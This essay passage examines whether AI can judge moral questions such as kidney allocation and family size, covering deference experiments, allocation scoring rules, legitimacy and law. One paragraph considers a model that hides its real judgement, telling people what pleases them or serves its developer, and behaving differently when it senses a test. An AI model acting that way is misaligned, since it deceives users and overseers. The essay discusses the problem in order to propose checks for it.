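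| It gets cases right where nearly everyone agrees | It rarely makes obvious mistakes | By going wrong only in hard cases |

Agreement with people is the weakest of these tests. In a society that accepted slavery, a machine tested this way would have scored lower for condemning slavery.

Cases where nearly everyone agrees after careful thought are more useful for ruling machines out than for showing that they can be trusted. If a machine judged 300 such cases without a mistake, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent. But this would hold only for similar cases, and people want a better judge mainly for cases where they disagree.

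Researchers could set a harder test using questions that people used to get wrong. For slavery, they could train a model only on writing from a time when the arguments against it already existed but most people in power rejected them, and see which side the model's answers supported. If the answers supported the later view, that would be evidence that a machine can judge better than most of the people it learned from. Researchers would still have to assume that the later view is correct, which is safe for slavery but less so for recent changes in opinion.

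People can assess reasons without trusting whoever produced them, which gives reasons an advantage over verdicts. A hospital could show the machine's reasons, unattributed, to people who disagree about a case, along with the best reasons on the other side. If many changed their minds and still held the new view months later, that would be better evidence than a high rating right after reading.

Møller suggests checking whether a moral judge is free from distorting influences and has relevant experience. The tests of wording and irrelevant traits partly cover the distorting influences. The experience requirement is harder for a language model to meet. It has been trained on many accounts of people raising children or regretting that they had none, but it has never made a choice and lived with the results. In 2022 Møller knew of no app that judged better than an average adult. Models have improved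 greatly since then, but many of those in the kidney studies would still fail some of these tests.

All five tests also assume that the machine is honest about its judgement and its reasons. A machine might judge well but give an answer that doesn't match its judgement, because its training rewarded answers that please people or because its developer profits from certain choices.

Testers can check some of this. If the app gives a child's future emissions as its reason, they could ask it to assume those emissions would be zero and see whether its answer changes. They could tell it which answer Ann and Greg hope for and see whether its answer stays the same. They could also compare how it behaves with and without signs that someone is testing it. People see only what a machine reports, so they shouldn't follow one that fails these checks, however good its hidden judgement may be.

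### How people respond to a machine's moral advice

In practice, people don't wait for tests like these. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than that of the New York Times ethics columnist.

High ratings don't show how the advice affects people's judgements. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in three studies of people in the UK, using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

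In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice about each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but his advice did not affect their answers significantly more.

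In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with a system called AdviceAI, and then answered again after reading its advice. The researchers had secretly told AdviceAI to be either helpful or useless in the chat. When one person asked how to deal with lazy teammates, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People who got the useless version trusted it much less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much as the helpful version's did. The average change across all participants was 18.5 points.

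The third study tested whether the reasons mattered. This time 663 people used the helpful version, which then gave selfish advice in one of three forms:

- **With good reasons:** the same advice as in the earlier studies.
- **With no reasons:** a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma.
- **With absurd reasons:** for example, that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

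The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, although the researchers hadn't predicted this and are cautious about it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it "seems good enough".

That may be too strong. The summary repeated that one buyer would pay $200 and the other $300, so participants could easily have thought of the main selfish reason themselves. A shift of 7 points on a 100-point scale is also small, and people may be more careful about a child than about a laptop. But the second study is worrying however we interpret the third. Lange's approach requires people to hold back from following a system that has a record of bad advice, and participants in the second study noticed the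 record but it didn't affect their answers.

The experiments also show that advice can be persuasive without being correct. The same model wrote both selfish and altruistic advice about the same laptop, and both kinds shifted people's answers, though at most one could have been right about what to do. If Ann and Greg find the app's case for having no child convincing, they should ask it for an equally good case for having one before they decide how much to trust their conviction.

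Dillion's evidence of skill has a similar weakness. Ordinary Americans rated GPT-4o's advice, and a machine with better judgment than theirs would sometimes give advice they thought was wrong. Training that rewards high ratings could make a model sound wiser without improving its judgment.

### Predicting our own better judgement

Perhaps a machine could help people judge better without their having to accept its views. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg propose a program for the surgeon at 3 a.m. that would predict what she herself would choose if she were informed, rational and impartial. The idea comes from ideal observer theory, on which we can learn what is wrong by asking what such a person would disapprove of. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat that disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, and accept that an ideal observer could be mistaken.

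They take part of the method from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In the 1970s he argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Later research supported him, according to *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. Researchers could study kidney decisions in a similar way:

- **Ignorance:** give people different amounts of information about the patients and measure how their choices change.
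- **Confusion:** describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether a feature counts for much more when there is too much to take in.
- **Bias:** hide traits such as race and religion, then check whether related details are still affecting the choices.

This proposal avoids some of the trouble with deference. The surgeon forms her own view first, and the program holds her to standards she already accepts, since almost nobody defends a moral judgement by saying it came from ignorance or prejudice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare the program to satnav, which drivers trust over their own sense of direction. But a driver chooses the destination and can see whether she has arrived. The surgeon can't check the prediction so easily, because no fully informed and impartial version of her exists. Researchers could at least test parts of it by predicting how people's choices will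 change when they learn a particular fact, and then telling them.

Others fear that people who rely on such programs will lose the skill of making moral judgements and then fail to notice the program's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think these dangers are overblown and that fewer moral mistakes would be worth the risk. They don't offer much evidence for this, and the participants who took advice from a system they had just seen fail are reason for concern. A hospital could reduce the danger by making surgeons record their own choice and reasons before seeing the program's answer.

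It is also hard to say which influences are errors. If the surgeon gives a feature more weight after reading a longer description, she may be confused, or the extra details may have changed what the feature means. Having five children might strengthen a patient's claim until she learns that he was convicted of abusing them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that their tests may not easily distinguish confusion from a change in meaning.

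Impartiality causes even more trouble outside the hospital. A surgeon shouldn't favour a patient because she likes him, so removing that influence would improve her choice. Ann and Greg's wish for a child of their own is also partial, and a program that removed it might well predict that their "better" selves would have no child. But that wish is much of what their question is about, so it doesn't distort their view of it. Before using the program, they would have to decide whether the wish should count, which is most of the moral question they wanted help with.

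## Who may decide, and can that authority be given to a machine?

Suppose a machine passed every test of moral judgement anyone could think of, and it correctly recommended a limit of one child per couple. A couple could still ask what gave anyone the right to force this on them, and saying that the machine is usually right would be a poor answer.

The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake in that answer the "expert/boss fallacy". Writing for Cato Unbound (2006), an online forum for political debate, he summed it up as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best gave people the right to rule, we could find out whether Catholics may impose their laws on everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism is true. Estlund thinks the same reasoning fails for economists, and it seems to fail for machines too:

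1. A law about births or water binds everyone, including people who disagree with it for sensible reasons.
2. Someone's expertise gives them the right to impose such a law only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise.
3. Reasonable people can doubt that a particular machine is the best moral judge.
4. So the machine's good judgement doesn't give it the right to decide.

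Couples can choose to follow an app's advice about having children. But Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most of us never consented to our government's authority, so that authority needs some other basis.

The second premise is the weakest. Thomas Mulligan objects that it would also rule out democracy, along with every other plausible system. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepts that a majority bosses people too, and says he never meant that all bosses are illegitimate. A vote has one advantage over rule by experts, because the losers don't have to accept that they are worse judges than the winners. This partly answers Mulligan, though it may not satisfy someone who loses every vote.

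Another argument doesn't rely on this premise. According to *Authority and Expertise*, obeying an expert doesn't help us if identifying the expert and following her instructions is as hard as working out the answer ourselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different answers on whether having children strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney. A hospital would have to work out which model's judgement was better, which is about as hard as the original question. Better tests of moral judgement would weaken this argument but not Estlund's.

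### Reasons, a say and a means of appeal

If people can't agree on how to share something scarce, they may still be able to agree on a fair way of deciding. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed one for healthcare, which they call accountability for reasonableness. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* lists its four conditions, which would apply to a kidney roughly like this:

- **Relevance:** the hospital gives reasons that fair-minded people could accept. Years of life gained would pass, but churchgoing wouldn't.
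- **Publicity:** it publishes its rule and the reasons for it.
- **Appeals:** patients can challenge decisions, and the hospital revises the rule when someone finds a fault.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the hospital does all this.

Many rules could meet these conditions, so somebody still has to choose one. Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, consider leaving the choice to the patient's own doctor, but two doctors might then treat similar patients differently. A team of doctors would be more consistent but may lack the expertise to justify the moral part of the rule. Ethicists could help justify it, but Battisti and Mannelli don't think ethicists know the true answer. They would give the choice to a political representative, advised by experts, because people in a democracy will go on disagreeing about it.

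A patient needs a chance to challenge the rule for allocating kidneys, or the facts recorded about her, before a kidney arrives. A donated kidney lasts only a day or two outside the body, so the transplant can't wait for a panel to hear her appeal. A government planning limits on births has far more time and therefore less excuse for acting without hearing objections.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that officials who use a machine to allocate healthcare are governing. Explaining the decision to the patient who lost out is therefore not enough, because ordinary members of the community must be able to work out whether the officials are governing legitimately. Lazar describes three obstacles to this. Companies keep their systems secret, the systems have too many parts for one person to understand, and the patterns a model learns may make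 no sense even to experts. A government could deal with secrecy by refusing to buy secret systems, but the other two problems are much harder. One scholar quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) warns that such opacity can stop citizens from taking part in decisions and contesting them.

### When there is no time to ask

Suppose a dam is about to fail, and a machine has four minutes to open a gate that will flood ten homes but save a town. Most people would want it to open the gate without waiting for a hearing, so being right may seem enough to give a machine the authority to decide.

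I shouldn't conclude much from the four minutes, though, because the people who installed the machine had years to discuss which homes it could flood.

 

A machine's authority in an unforeseen emergency could end once people have time to review what it did, just as a passer-by may direct traffic around a crash only until the police arrive.

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic are a harder case, because hospitals had to choose between patients before governments had told them how. A society of Italian intensive care doctors published its own criteria. Battisti and Mannelli call this the first effort to make such criteria transparent, and they distinguish choosing criteria, which can happen in advance, from applying them at the bedside, which often can't wait. A triage machine's speed is therefore useful only for applying the criteria.

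An emergency doesn't remove every limit either. *Human rights and COVID-19 triage* argues that hospitals trying to save more lives must still avoid direct discrimination and keep their policies necessary and proportionate.

### Courts, lotteries and scoring rules

Societies already hand over some life-and-death choices, so perhaps a machine would be nothing new.

In 1995 an English health authority refused to pay for a second bone marrow transplant for Jaymee Bowen, a girl with leukaemia. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) quotes the judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, who said that someone had to decide how a limited budget could do the most good for the most patients, and that a court could not make that judgement. The court checked whether the authority had acted lawfully and left the decision to the authority.

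Lotteries come closer to a machine that decides. In December 1969 the United States drew capsules containing birthdays to decide which young men to call up first for the Vietnam War. Officials had mixed the capsules badly, and the army eventually called men born on 26 of December's 31 days, when a fair draw would have averaged about 17. Outsiders found the fault because the draw was public, and officials mixed the next one more carefully.

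The UK's liver score also chooses between patients without a person weighing each case. These examples are good evidence that a human doesn't have to make every choice. But a public body adopted each procedure, outsiders could examine it, and somebody had the power to change it. A machine could meet those conditions too, depending on what it does.

### Applying weights and setting them

Since March 2023 the American transplant network has ranked patients waiting for lungs on a 100-point scale. A patient can get up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 20 for being under 18, and 5 for having once donated an organ. The remaining points are for things like being hard to match and being at a hospital close to the donor. A computer that adds up these points has no authority of its own, because the network decides how many each factor is worth. When the network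 found that patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants, it changed the points within months.

A language model told to "rank these patients fairly" has to set the weight of each criterion itself. It may use different weights tomorrow, and patients who object to the weights have nobody to ask to change them.

Many systems fall somewhere in between. A public body might tell a machine to "put the worst off first" and leave it to decide whether that means the sickest patient or the youngest. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the decision the machine makes. Technical choices can also contain weights, as the liver score's five-year limit does, so the public body would need to approve those choices too.

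### Taking the weights from a survey

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get weights from the public. When patients swap donors in a kidney exchange, a program finds the largest possible number of transplants, but several sets of swaps may reach that number while leaving different patients out. The researchers used public judgements to break these ties:

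1. They asked 100 people to name features of patients that a kidney policy ought to consider, and features it ought not to. They kept the three with the most support, which were age, health-related behaviour and general health.
2. They asked 289 other people to choose between pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer.
3. They gave each type of patient a score, *p*, so that the chance of people choosing patient *i* over patient *j* was *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).
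4. They had the program find the maximum number of transplants first, and use the scores only to choose between equally large sets of swaps.

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a similar patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. From these scores, the formula predicts that 81 per cent of people would choose the healthy patient. As Freedman and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that saving the healthy patient is four times as important. The lowest type, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission, scored 0.0028. If a hospital added up the scores, one top-scoring patient would outweigh about 360 of the lowest-scoring patients. Using the scores only to break ties avoids that result.

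Even so, the tie-breaks had a large effect on who was matched. In simulations, the program matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores, but with them it matched patients of the highest-ranked type nearly twice as often as those of the lowest. Almost all the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made little difference, so the public's ranking mattered much more than the exact numbers.

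In the survey, the researchers had mentioned age as an example, which probably encouraged people to name it. Nine people wanted the policy to consider criminal records and four opposed this, but criminal records dropped out because the researchers kept only the top three features. The participants were online workers, and the researchers say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and doctors. One of the researchers, John Dickerson, told The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* that he didn't think anyone on the team wanted to fully crowdsource organ allocation.

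A survey like this also gives people a very limited say. The participants didn't hear each other's reasons, and patients who lose most of the ties can't vote the participants out. A public body could use the results as evidence, but it would still have to take responsibility for the weights.

### Checking the public's views against moral theory

Public preferences can also be unjust. Savulescu reports that people in his team's surveys preferred saving patients without disabilities to saving disabled patients. His method, collective reflective equilibrium, compares the public's views about cases with several moral theories, then adjusts the views or the theories until they fit together. It develops an idea from Rawls, who described individuals or small groups reasoning this way.

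Suppose a hospital can save a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old. Most people would save the 20-year-old. Utilitarianism supports that choice because the younger patient will probably live longer. Contractualism also supports it in Savulescu's simple version, where we choose without knowing which patient we are. He treats this agreement between public opinion and the two theories as strong support for the policy. He argues against the public's preference in many cases involving disability, because people who are blind, deaf or paralysed report being as happy as others once they have adapted.

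That improves on counting preferences, but Savulescu admits it isn't clear how to choose between the theory and the public's views when they conflict. Until someone settles that, whoever runs the exercise has a lot of power over the result. The choice of theories also affects the result, and he accepts that a full exercise would include more than the three he compares. His team's procedure for allocating ventilators drew on public surveys but didn't try to reconcile them with the theories, so the full method remains largely untested.

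The philosopher John Harris rejects using preference surveys to decide who lives, calling the idea "outrageous in the extreme". Savulescu agrees that a preference needs moral reasons behind it, but replies that philosophers also disagree about theories and that a democracy can't ignore what its citizens think. Harris's objection is a good reason not to copy survey results into a machine, but it doesn't rule out using them to find where a policy needs a better defence.

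Population policy would be a hard test of the method. Savulescu and colleagues asked 198 British people to compare possible future worlds, and 69 per cent preferred 2 million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75. The larger population would have 24 times as many years of life, so the total view would favour it if those years were equally good. The method doesn't show whether the respondents' preference or the total view should give way. And the people whose existence depends on the policy can't answer a survey or appeal against the decision.

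### Who answers for a wrong decision?

If a patient dies because a kidney meant for them went to someone else by mistake, who should be held responsible depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
| --- | --- |
| Staff entered the wrong test result | The hospital |
| The program predicted survival badly | The developer, and whoever approved the program |
| The rule gave too little weight to years of life | The public body that set the weights |
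| The surgeon missed a clear sign of an error | The surgeon, if she had time to notice it |
| A language model chose bad weights of its own | Whoever put it in charge |

People are most likely to dispute the last row. The developer could say that it never chose those weights, and the hospital could say that it couldn't have foreseen them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A government could close much of it by requiring whoever puts a machine in charge to accept liability beforehand. New EU rules that apply from December 2026 treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. But an unfair weight may not count as a defect, and a family could receive compensation without learning why the patient lost out.

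A machine's mistake can also spread further than one doctor's. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program with secret workings that American courts have used to inform decisions about detention before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness, even though nobody in those places had elected the head of the company.

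### Is human sign-off a real check?

Hospitals could require a doctor to approve every recommendation. This helps only if the doctor would notice a bad one, but the people in the study by Landes and colleagues followed advice from a system they had just seen fail.

Experts can make the same mistake. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 to 45 per cent. The study was small, and moral choices may differ from reading scans, but a doctor approving a kidney offer in the middle of the night is unlikely to be much more careful.

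Weak human oversight of a machine may be worse than none if it shifts the blame to the overseer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for the failures of an automated system she barely controlled. Patients' families can suffer too. *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare* warns that if doctors simply defer to an app about whether to withdraw treatment, the family may feel that they have abandoned the patient to a machine.

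The doctor's sign-off is a meaningful check only if she has time, the relevant facts, and the freedom to refuse without having to give more justification than she would for agreeing. The hospital could test her by putting deliberate errors into practice cases and counting how many she catches. But even a careful doctor sees one case at a time, and she could approve hundreds of reasonable-looking liver offers without noticing that the score favoured older patients overall. Someone therefore also has to audit the scoring rule.

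### What constitutions and laws allow

Some lawyers argue that a state violates human dignity if it lets an algorithm decide who dies, because doing so reduces people to numbers in a calculation. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court used a similar idea to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. In *Triage 4.0*, Helbing, Beschorner and colleagues (2021) ask whether data-driven medicine is still compatible with the constitution.

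The objection is strongest when the state would kill someone who was otherwise safe. It is weaker when a hospital allocates a kidney, because one patient must go without it whatever the hospital decides. It also applies to committees, which can reduce patients to numbers too. A patient might still reasonably object that no person ever considered her case.

German law also shows how hard it can be to say which body may decide. In 2021 the Constitutional Court told the federal parliament to protect disabled people if hospitals had to ration intensive care. Parliament responded with a law that based the choice on patients' current, short-term chances of survival. In 2025 the court struck down that law because the federal parliament lacked the power to make it.

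The EU's AI Act allows machines to be used in emergency patient triage but classes them as "high-risk", so their makers must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and must stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Patients can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for triage systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention advising a government on how many children people may have.

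Existing data protection law also limits automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a hospital might not avoid the rule by having a doctor approve whatever the machine recommends. The UK loosened its own version in 2025 but kept stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health records.

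### What the public thinks

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 people in the UK about using AI to allocate livers. They found that 69.2 per cent considered it acceptable, compared with 84.3 per cent for AI in medicine generally. Many of them also had doubts:

| View | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| AI would be more consistent than humans | 89% |
| A transplant committee should be able to override it | 87.2% |
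| AI would be less biased than humans | 82% |
| AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of a case | 73.3% |
| AI would dehumanise healthcare | 61.6% |
| I would be less likely to donate my organs | 10.5% |

The last figure may matter most to a health service, because losing even a tenth of donors would lead to deaths. Some of those people might not have donated anyway, but the survey didn't measure this.

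Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues think support like this, if larger studies confirm it, would give the use of AI democratic legitimacy. Such support would help, but people can find a system acceptable without having had any say in its rules. The participants were also split on how to build the AI. About 41 per cent wanted it to learn from past human decisions, 35 per cent wanted people to program its aims, and the rest were neutral.

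The survey used a small sample from an online panel, and its questions about acceptability didn't offer a human decision-maker as an alternative. Earlier studies that did offer one usually found that people preferred humans for medical and moral decisions, although opinion on kidney allocation was fairly evenly split. The survey also took place in 2022, before ChatGPT made language models familiar. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues later asked ChatGPT to allocate livers, its answers were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

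Participants rated accuracy as the most important quality in a decision-maker and ranked the ability to understand its decisions fourth out of five, just above empathy. That ranking makes sense for predicting survival, but patients who want to know whether a year of life should count for more than a year of waiting need to see the reasons for the weighting.
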